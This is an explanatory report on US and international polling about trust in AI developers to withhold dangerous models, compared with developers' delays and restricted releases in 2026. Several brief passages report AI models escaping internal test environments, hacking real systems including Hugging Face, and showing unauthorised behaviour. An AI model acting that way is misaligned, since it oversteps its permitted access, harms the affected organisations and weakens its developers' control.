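# Public trust in AI developers to hold back dangerous models, compared with what developers have done

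## What does it mean for an AI developer to hold back, and for the public to trust it to?

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Policy writers call these companies developers, and they call models at or near the highest capability so far frontier models. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. With the same skills, they can help a criminal break into a network or give a novice useful advice on a biological weapon. Developers test for such abilities and occasionally delay a model or limit who may use it because of the results. In most places, no law requires them to delay or restrict a model. The public bears part of the risk and has to decide how far to rely on the companies' own choices.

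### Where a developer can stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, the model learns general patterns from that data. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then build it into a product, for instance by adding a filter against harmful requests. After releasing the product, they monitor and update it. The stages overlap in practice, so a company may learn something alarming about a model at almost any point.

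A developer can hold back a model as early as training. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Some of the work soon resumed, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold, according to Liu (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored.

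A developer can also finish a model and keep it inside the company. This protects outsiders from misuse, but the model can still do harm. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). When Anthropic delayed the release of its newest model that November, it therefore also limited its own employees' use of the model.

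Restricted access is a step closer to public release. The developer gives the model to selected organisations while everyone else waits, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The restriction can be short. Google held Gemini 4 Argon back from the general public on 30 September 2026, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for businesses and consumers on 13 October.

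A limited release that the company plans from the start to widen is usually called a staged release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes giving a few selected customers access first, through an interface that the developer hosts, and adding more if no serious problems appear. The delay gives the developer time to find faults before they harm more people.

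A developer can also choose to release a model only with safeguards in place. Several developers did this in 2025, when they could not rule out that new models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 had a similar reason, as its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for the more capable model. Safeguards are a weaker form of restraint than withholding a model, because users can still sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

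The last possibility is withdrawing a model after release, which depends on where the model runs. Under structured access, a term from the researcher Toby Shevlane, people use a model through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that structured access and staged release are both decisions a developer makes about its own interface. They are ways for a company to hold back, but they don't establish who could make it do so.

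### Why open weights cannot be taken back

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has them can run the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the ways to release a model into six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted and cloud access to downloadable and fully open. The important change comes when people can download the weights, because the developer or its cloud provider can no longer switch the model off once there are copies on machines the developer doesn't know about.

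Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, users can remove the safeguards fairly easily, and the developer no longer sees what people do with the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore emphasizes precautions before release. Developers should test how dangerous the model becomes when someone deliberately retrains it for harm, and should filter dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) focuses even earlier, on design choices made before training begins, because the developer cannot revise them after the weights are released.

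A developer can still release a model openly in stages, offering hosted access first and publishing the weights only if it is confident that the risk is minimal. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, so a mistaken judgement is more serious at that step. It can still be justified, because open weights benefit researchers and firms with little money, and keeping every powerful model closed concentrates power in a few companies, a tension that Solaiman also stresses.

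### Voluntary, requested and required restraint

Anthropic's six-week delay was voluntary, since no authority ordered it and the company could have released the model. In June 2026, OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners after the Trump administration asked for a slower release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Restraint required by statute and backed by a penalty is still rare. Managing AI risk remains largely voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a small number of jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal duties. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act were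 due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the scientific report of that name.

One way to sort cases is by what would have happened if the developer had refused. Refusing a voluntary delay brings bad publicity at most, while refusing a legal duty brings a sanction. The consequences of refusing a request are often unclear, so requests are hard to classify. The GPT-5.6 episode came after an executive order that called on certain companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review. A company that declines still has to deal with the same government on other matters, and customer-by-customer approval looks much like licensing.

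The timing of a delay can also make its motive hard to judge. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because greater persistence in completing tasks had to be weighed against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain's reason may be the full explanation, but the company may also have wanted a delay to point to at the White House, and an outsider cannot tell.

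Developers can also act because they expect a law or hope for one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the November delay, sets out principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has already taken towards them voluntarily. Amodei writes that the risk depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He gives little attention to the difference between the two, but it is the one that matters most to the public, who need to trust a developer only when holding back is voluntary.

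### Three beliefs inside one word

That last claim follows from a standard definition of trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. People can cooperate without trusting each other when an outside authority reliably punishes bad conduct, so someone who expects a developer to obey a well-enforced law is relying mainly on the enforcement.

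Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. They had two individuals in a workplace in mind, but later researchers applied the scheme to firms. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes how McKnight and colleagues applied it to online shops, as beliefs about a vendor's competence, benevolence and integrity. For AI developers, the three beliefs are roughly as follows.

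Trust in a developer's competence is the belief that its tests would reveal a dangerous ability and that its staff would interpret the results correctly. This trust is specific to a domain, because a developer can be very good at building models without being good at judging what a terrorist could do with them.

To believe a developer is benevolent is to believe that the people in charge care about the public for reasons other than their own profit. A company has no feelings, so in practice this is a belief about its managers and what its owners reward.

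Trust in a developer's integrity is the belief that it will keep its word. Mayer and colleagues write that people judge integrity partly by whether someone has acted consistently and whether their actions match their words. A developer's record of keeping promises to hold back is therefore most informative when it had strong reasons to break them, such as a rival's recent launch or investors waiting for a release.

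The three beliefs can vary independently, and a lack of any one may be enough to undermine trust. Ruth, a hypothetical retired chemistry teacher, has no doubt that a developer's testers would notice if a model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, and she supposes that most of them would be horrified. But she expects that if a competitor had just released its model and the board had promised revenue by the end of the quarter, the company would decide its danger threshold was badly drafted and release the model anyway. She holds the first belief but not the third. Her neighbour thinks nobody understands these systems well enough to test them. If a pollster asked whether they trust AI companies, both would answer "not much". Better tests might win over the neighbour but not Ruth, who wants somebody outside the company to have the power to block a release.

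Real critics divide along similar lines. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to accept that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also observed that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### How to read a poll about trust

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a fairly typical poll sample of 1,099 American adults. Survey firms recruited them from online panels between May and July 2023 to match census figures for age, education, race, gender, income and region. This matching corrects for traits that the census records, but not for others. For example, people who join online panels may be more at ease with technology than their neighbours. An American sample also can't be used to infer what people think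 in India or Germany.

The margin of error measures only the error due to random sampling. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,099 people and a result of 50%, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. It is larger for subgroups, such as the roughly 305 adults under 35 in the same survey, for whom it is 5.6 points. A change between two polls of this size has a margin of about 4 points, so a rise in trust from 30% to 33% may be due to sampling error alone. The formula assumes random selection, so the true uncertainty of an online panel is probably larger.

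Wording often matters more than any of this. In the survey, people said how far they trust "companies" as one part of AI systems, whether they trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", and whether they trust the creators of an AI to control "all current and future versions" of it. The second question concerns benevolence and the third competence. The third also sets a very high bar, since somebody who is content with today's models but unsure about those of 2040 can hardly answer yes. None of the three is about whether companies keep promises. Bullock and colleagues average the answers into a single score for trust in the industry, which is reasonable for their purpose but doesn't show Ruth's particular doubt.

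On the questions about profits and control, the researchers scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, so an average of 4 could describe a public evenly divided between yes and no or one that has no opinion. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Respondents in the same survey could rate both "I support" and "I oppose" government regulation that slows AI development, on a scale from 1 to 7. Support averaged 4.90, so perfectly consistent respondents would have averaged 3.10 on opposition. The actual average was 3.40. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason for caution with any poll that offers a statement in only one direction.

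### General opinions, particular decisions

Poll questions about trust mostly refer to "companies" or "creators" in general, while the developers' record consists of single decisions, each about one model under particular pressures. Between June and September 2026, for example, OpenAI limited one release at a government's request, suspended some of its training and delayed another model. A respondent who has to give one answer about AI companies must average these decisions with the conduct of every other developer, including those that held nothing back.

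The record is incomplete because outsiders know little about how companies use models internally. A company may decide to hold a model back, or to go ahead with it, without the public ever finding out. Even an announced pause is hard to interpret. Liu reported that online commenters asked what evidence they would ever see that OpenAI had met its own safety conditions, and that some suspected "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a disappointing training run. It is still possible to compare the general expectation that people report with what named developers did when a particular model worried them, and see how often their conduct matched that expectation.

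## How much do Americans trust AI developers to act safely on their own?

In polls from late 2025 and 2026, between 14% and 33% of Americans expressed some trust in AI companies or the people who run them, and very few expressed a lot of trust. The figure depends heavily on the question. Americans are more willing to believe that companies will build AI responsibly than to let them decide what is safe, and voluntary restraint leaves that decision to the companies.

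### The people who run AI companies

In YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll dated 13 November, people rated how trustworthy the leaders of major AI companies are in general. The question doesn't mention safety, so the answers also reflect people's views of these executives' wealth, politics or treatment of workers. Even a very low rating would be weak evidence about whether people expect a company to hold back a dangerous model.

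Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 3% of adults have a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% have some, 29% do not have much and 45% have none. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

The interviews ran from 24 to 27 September, after a summer of security incidents that included the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The answers can't reflect OpenAI's announcement on 28 September that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, or President Trump's announcement on 29 September of an agreement under which the AI industry would police itself on safety.

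In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans said they worry that AI companies haven't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported that 73% also considered safe and responsible development more important than keeping the United States ahead of other countries, while 23% put the lead first.

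Someone can be confident that a developer would hold back a model that helps build weapons and still worry that the industry has done too little about scams or about children who use chatbots. So the first 73% does not measure how many people expect companies to release dangerous models.

### Anthropic or the government

The survey company Verasight asked a narrower question in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. The question, prefaced with "If you had to pick", was "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Of the 1,690 adults who answered, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

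Verasight's two articles about the survey differ slightly. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) gives the field dates as 18 to 29 June, but it came out on 29 June. The full results and the July article, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), both give 18 and 19 June. A few percentages also differ by one point, probably because of rounding.

The June article stresses that twice as many people trust the government as trust Anthropic. That ratio is correct, but it covers only the 44% who picked a side. It is not surprising that so many were undecided, since only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, Anthropic's model, and about 9% had used it in the previous month.

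Verasight then asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. The government's share was 19 points higher than on the earlier question, which required knowledge of a specific dispute, while the companies' share was almost the same. The two questions are not equivalent, because someone can want the government to have the final say without thinking it is the better judge. Even so, many people with no view about Anthropic's model seem to have had one about who should be in charge, and few of them seem to have favoured the companies.

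In a third question, Verasight asked why AI companies have proposed regulations for their own industry. Only 9% thought the proposals are primarily meant to protect the public, 43% thought they primarily benefit the companies, 15% thought both motives count equally, and 33% weren't sure. Among adults under 30, 53% saw mainly self-interest. This question is about benevolence, and the answers bear on restraint because a company that announces a delay for safety reasons is also asking people to believe its stated motive.

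The same respondents nevertheless rated AI companies higher than companies in several other industries. Asked whether AI companies do more good or more harm, 27% said more good, 37% more harm and 37% about equal amounts. That puts them between pharmaceutical companies (35% more good, 31% more harm) and oil and gas companies (25% and 40%). Social media companies did much worse, at 16% and 51%, and tobacco companies worse still.

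### Confidence that companies will be responsible

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, found the highest level of trust. From 17 to 23 February 2026, it asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Of these, 2% had a great deal, 6% quite a bit, 25% some, 38% not too much and 21% none, while 6% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI*, 2026). Pew recruits its survey panel by drawing home addresses at random (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*), which is better than relying on volunteers because people can't join simply by signing up.

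In Pew's survey, a third of Americans had at least some trust in the companies, while only a quarter had at least some confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Verasight found more trust in government than in companies, although the two surveys took place only four months apart.

The most likely reason is that Pew asked about each institution's ability to do its own job. A respondent can expect companies to build AI fairly responsibly and Congress to regulate it badly, and still want an elected government to decide when a company's judgement about safety is disputed. Verasight asked about who should decide. Voluntary restraint means accepting the company's judgement, so Verasight's figures are more relevant to it than Pew's, even though Pew has the better sample.

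Pew had asked the same question in August 2024, with almost identical results. The share with little or no confidence in companies was 59% both times. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that this share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, but rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

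Low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI changed in the same directions but by more, falling from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rising from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains most of this change. It may also explain some of the change in confidence in companies, if people associate the AI industry with an administration that has promoted it. Pew's measure of confidence in companies would then partly reflect opinions of the president.

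Gallup and Bentley University ask a similar question every year, but about businesses in general. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Most businesses that use AI don't develop it, so a respondent may be thinking of a bank with an automated helpline. Among adults under 30, the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

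### Anthropic's own survey, and the people who use AI most

Anthropic (2026) published the largest of these surveys, the Anthropic Public Record. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel. Only 15% trusted AI companies with decisions about AI's development and use, while 20% trusted the federal government, 20% international bodies, and 19% state and local government. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%.

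With so many respondents, the margin of error is only 0.6 points. The sample size makes the ranking reliable for the kind of people who join online panels, though it doesn't remove the bias of using such a panel. Companies came last, but only five points behind the federal government, which suggests that much of the distrust extends to any powerful institution.

Anthropic, an AI developer, paid for this survey, which is a reason to look for bias. It probably wasn't trying to make the industry appear trustworthy, since it published a result that put AI companies last. Other findings are more convenient for Anthropic. For example, 71% of respondents want government involvement in AI, and Anthropic's own policy proposals include mandatory independent testing of frontier models.

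The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower and more tightly controlled AI development, also asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. In its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and the technology companies developing AI came fourth. One in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The two sponsors have different interests and offered different lists of institutions, but in both surveys scientists or experts did well and companies came below government.

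Anthropic also looked separately at the roughly 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. These heavy users trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than the public did, and were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71% of Americans overall, and their preferences in eight policy areas were nearly the same as the public's.

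The survey can't show that using AI makes people trust its developers, because heavy users differ from other people in many ways. They are more often young, male, urban, employed and college-educated, and nearly two thirds describe themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. They also trust governments more than other people do, which suggests that some of them are more trusting in general. The finding does show that people can trust companies more than average without wanting to leave the companies alone.

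Two other surveys suggest some caution about how widely this applies. Just Capital (2026), an organisation that studies what the public expects of large companies, polled 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026 about who should oversee AI. Among daily AI users, 29% chose an industry coalition, compared with 18% of the whole sample. If a quarter of the sample used AI daily, the margin of error for that group would be nearly 6 points, so the true difference could be well below or above 11 points.

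Just Capital's result is compatible with Anthropic's because Anthropic asked whether government should be involved, while Just Capital asked who should provide oversight. A daily user could easily want an industry body to run inspections and the government to back it.

The second survey is from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% of heavy users said in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Annenberg defined heavy use much more broadly than Anthropic did, as using AI "many times" or "almost every day" in a month, which about a third of its sample did. The 8-point gap is within the margin of error for groups of this size. Heavy users may be slightly less keen on regulation than other people, but clear majorities of them want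 more of it.

### The questions closest to restraint

None of these polls asked whether a developer would withhold a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. The closest questions are in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, which researches attitudes to AI and animals. Bullock and colleagues used the survey's 2023 data to study how trust and perceived risk relate to support for regulation.

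According to a summary of a Sentience Institute survey, 23% of US adults trust AI companies to put safety above profits, and 27% trust an AI's creators to keep control of it and its later versions. The full report, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), explains that such percentages are the share of all respondents who answered "yes" rather than "no" or "not sure". The other 77% on the first question therefore include people who were unsure as well as those who answered "no".

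The question about profits is close to a question about restraint, because holding back a model usually costs money. But the wording is vague, since "put safety over profits" could mean delaying a product by a week or permanently giving up a market to a competitor. A company might do the first and not the second, so even a respondent who knew this would have no correct answer.

The question about control measures trust in restraint less directly. A developer that knows it can't control a model has a strong reason to hold it back, so a person could answer "no" and still expect the developer to behave well, or could believe that developers fully control their models and will release them recklessly. The two results differ by 4 points, and each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the difference is too small to show that people doubt companies' motives more than their competence.

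These answers date from May to July 2023. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another AIMS survey and supplement in 2025 but gives no results for either question. The 2023 percentages are best treated as a baseline from before the first widely reported decisions to hold models back because of their abilities in hacking or biology.

Morning Consult, a polling company, came close to asking about honesty in its *AI Trust Report 2026*, which includes statements that US AI companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products" and "upfront about the limitations and potential risks." The first statement is about benevolence, and the second is closer to integrity, since a company that conceals a risk can't credibly promise to act on it. The positive statements that most people agreed with were about practical uses, such as access to information and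 scientific research.

A better question would describe a specific decision. A pollster could ask people to suppose that a company's tests show its new model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, and that a competitor has just released a similar model. People would then estimate how likely the company is to delay the release until it has fixed the problem. The pollster could omit the competitor for a random half of the sample to measure how much people think competition matters. The answers could be compared directly with what companies have done, whereas existing polls measure a general attitude that can only be compared loosely with particular decisions.

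### Why the figures differ so much

The main results are easier to compare side by side. The last column combines the positive answers, including "some" where that was an option.

| Source | When people answered | What they judged | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | Anthropic, against the government, as judge of a model's safety | 14% |
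| Gallup | 2026 | Businesses' responsible use of AI | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | US companies' responsible development and use of AI | 33% |
| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025 | AI companies as decision-makers on AI | 15% |
| *Public opinion on AI safety* | May–July 2023 | AI companies' willingness to put safety over profits | 23% |

The two lowest figures come from questions about whom people trust to make a decision, while the highest comes from a question about conduct. This is probably the most important difference, because people distinguish between the two. A patient may trust a drug company to make its pills carefully and still not want the company to decide whether the pills go on sale.

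Both results also depend heavily on counting "some" as trust. That answer accounts for 25 of the 33 points in Pew's result and 21 of the 24 in Quinnipiac's. Without it, the share is 8% for Pew and 3% for Quinnipiac. In Pew's scale, "some" is the middle of five levels, so a person without strong feelings can choose it as a neutral answer. Quinnipiac's scale has four levels and no middle, and "some" is the second highest.

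Pollsters also differ in how they handle people without an opinion. About 2% of Quinnipiac's sample gave no answer on trust in leaders, and 7% of Pew's were unsure or skipped the question, but 56% of Verasight's chose the option saying they weren't familiar enough. Among people with an opinion, Anthropic's 14% in Verasight's survey becomes 32% and Pew's 33% becomes 36%, which shrinks the gap from 19 points to 4. The 14% is therefore low largely because most people chose neither of the two institutions Verasight offered. The two surveys may still disagree, because the people who had followed the dispute were not typical and Verasight made them choose between institutions.

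When a survey question names a company, people's feelings about that company affect their answers. Republicans were the most trusting party in Gallup's survey, and had more confidence in AI companies than Democrats did in Pew's. But in Verasight's survey, only 9% of Republicans trusted Anthropic to judge the model, compared with 14% of all respondents, while 38% of Republicans trusted the government. Anthropic was in a dispute with a Republican administration at the time, so many Republicans may have been taking their party's side.

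Verasight's survey also included a small experiment on the effect of a name. Respondents read about a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. A random half were told that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent left-wing politician, and the rest that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it. Among Republicans, it was 48% with his name and 59% without it. Nobody has published a similar experiment on trust in AI developers, but the 11-point difference among Republicans is a reason not to treat an answer about Anthropic as an answer about the industry.

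Survey results also depend on where respondents are recruited. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute put the same AIMS questions to 1,099 adults from standard survey panels, matched to the census on six characteristics, and to 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website that many academics use to recruit participants. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions, even though the researchers had used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. Prolific's participants saw less risk in AI, and 57% of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the panel sample.

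Differences in age, politics and experience with AI didn't reliably explain these gaps, so researchers could not have removed them by reweighting. The polls on trust use different panels and methods, which alone may explain some of the differences in the table. A difference of three or four points between two pollsters, such as Gallup and Quinnipiac, isn't worth interpreting.

### How opinion has changed

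Americans became wary of AI well before the events of 2026. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in November 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT launched, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

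Polls on trust in companies cover a shorter period. Pew's figure was the same in 2024 and 2026. Gallup's figure for businesses rose gradually from 2023 to 2025, then fell four points in 2026, but it is still somewhat higher than in 2023. Across these polls, public distrust set in early and has changed little overall, although young adults have recently become more distrustful and the political parties' views have moved apart.

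Two events in 2026 might have changed people's minds about developers' restraint. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April, and its dispute with the government followed in June. No pollster seems to have asked the same question about trust in developers shortly before and after these events. Pew last asked about companies in February, and Gallup asks only once a year, which is too rarely to isolate the effect of a few months. More general questions about AI have to serve as a substitute.

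In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in late June 2026. The margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points. If it was similar the year before, the margin for the change is about 2.5 points, so the rise may be only sampling error.

Annenberg's survey provides a stronger test because it questioned mostly the same people twice, which makes a change easier to detect. It questioned 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 took part both times. If the answers have the same variance σ² in both surveys and a correlation *r* between them, the variance of the average change is 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*n*, compared with 2σ²/*n* for two separate samples. Annenberg found correlations of 0.55 to 0.66, so people's answers were fairly stable and much of the random variation between individuals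 cancels out.

Opinion on AI in general hardly changed. The share of people who expect AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who think the government has done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. The 95% confidence intervals for both changes include zero, even when Annenberg compared each person with their own earlier answer. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance could explain, so the survey was able to detect a change of opinion over those months. It had no question about trust in companies, so a change in that could have gone unnoticed.

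Later polls show that opinion of AI has worsened only slightly, if at all. In September, 39% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI is having a negative effect on society, the highest share since the series began in March 2026 but only three points more than in August. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September, when it was 53%.

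Even a large shift in opinion after April or June would not have shown that Anthropic's decisions caused it, because other events in those months could also have affected what people told pollsters about AI companies. Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs in one day in April and cited their investment in AI, electricity prices rose near data centres, AI models broke into real companies' systems, and candidates campaigned on AI before the midterm elections. Many people also knew little about the events involving Anthropic. In Verasight's survey, 56% weren't familiar with the June dispute.

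It isn't clear whether holding back a model should raise or lower trust. One person may hear that a company withheld a dangerous model and conclude that the company is careful, while another concludes that it has built something dangerous and will build more. If similar numbers of people react each way, average trust stays the same even though many people have changed their minds. To separate these reactions, a researcher would have to tell a random half of a sample about the decision and then ask everyone the same questions about trust.

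## Do people in other countries, AI experts and company staff trust developers more?

People in much of Asia, Africa and South America trust AI more than Americans do. But the main international figures concern personal data, brands and AI at work, so they are weak evidence of whether people expect a company to hold back a dangerous model. AI experts expect far more good from AI than the American public does, yet expert reviewers have given developers poor marks for safety. Company staff who signed public letters mostly wanted people outside their company to have more power or information.

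### Trust in other countries

The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 48% agreed that they trust companies that use AI to protect their personal data, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics. The average has hardly changed from 50% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. More people, 55%, trusted AI itself not to discriminate against any group.

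The question about data is a poor measure of whether people trust developers to hold back dangerous models. Like Gallup's question about businesses, it includes companies that use AI but don't develop it, and protecting customers' data is a familiar duty that many countries enforce by law. Someone could trust such a company with their address and still not know whether an AI developer would delay a model that helps hackers.

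In 2026, Morning Consult found that net trust, the share of people who trust minus the share who distrust, averaged about +50 in Africa, South America and Asia, while distrust appeared almost only in rich English-speaking countries. In Japan, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained 15.5 percentage points in their share of users within a year, and trust rose with use. This is mainly evidence about consumers, who may trust a chatbot because it gives good recipes, without having thought about how its developer decides what to release.

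A study of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar pattern in the workplace. Overall, 53% of employees trusted AI for work purposes, compared with 40% to 48% in most North American and European countries. Trust was much higher in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where more than 80% of employees regularly used AI at work. The study defined trust as a willingness to rely on AI's output and to give it the information it needs, so it measured confidence in AI as a tool.

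The Melbourne researchers used an online survey, and their Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, so sampling alone is less likely to explain them. For at least some people, high trust doesn't seem to come from a detailed understanding of the technology. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that about half of the respondents don't feel they understand AI or when and how it is used, although two thirds use it regularly.

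Americans also stand out for how little they trust their government to regulate AI. In the Ipsos survey, 31% trusted it to do so responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries and well below the average of 54%. Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were almost as low, followed by Great Britain (39%) and Canada (40%). Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%). The exact ranking deserves some caution, because 44% of Americans told Pew in the same spring that they trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. That is 13 points above the Ipsos figure, while only 9 points separate the United States from Canada in Ipsos's ranking.

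Differences in trust in government make it harder to compare trust in AI companies across countries. A Singaporean who is comfortable with AI companies may be counting on the state to punish them if they misbehave, and might be no more confident than an American that a company would voluntarily hold back a dangerous model.

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so people in other countries largely depend on the restraint of foreign companies. Pew found that people tend to trust their own country most to regulate AI, but a government in Chile or Kenya has little power over a release decision in San Francisco. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union. Many people therefore have little confidence in the only government that could compel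 a foreign developer to hold back a model.

### What AI experts expect

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. The experts lived in the United States, had written or presented work for an AI conference in 2023 or 2024, and said their work relates to AI. They were much more hopeful than the public. Among the experts, 84% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. The gap was wider on how people do their jobs (73% against 23%) and on the economy (69% against 21%). It almost disappeared on elections, where only 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect.

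These answers are about AI's effects, and good effects don't depend on developers alone. An expert who thinks AI will improve medicine may be assuming that drug regulators and doctors will catch its mistakes. Experts also chose to work in AI, so it's unsurprising that they think well of it. Some were probably enthusiastic about it before they learned anything the public doesn't know.

In newer forecasts, experts tend to expect faster AI progress than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that asks both groups to predict specific milestones in AI. Stanford HAI reports that on questions about AI's capabilities, the public's forecasts matched the experts' in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. So the experts' optimism doesn't come from a belief that AI will stay weak. If anything, they have more reason than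 the public to think a developer will some day have a model it ought to hold back.

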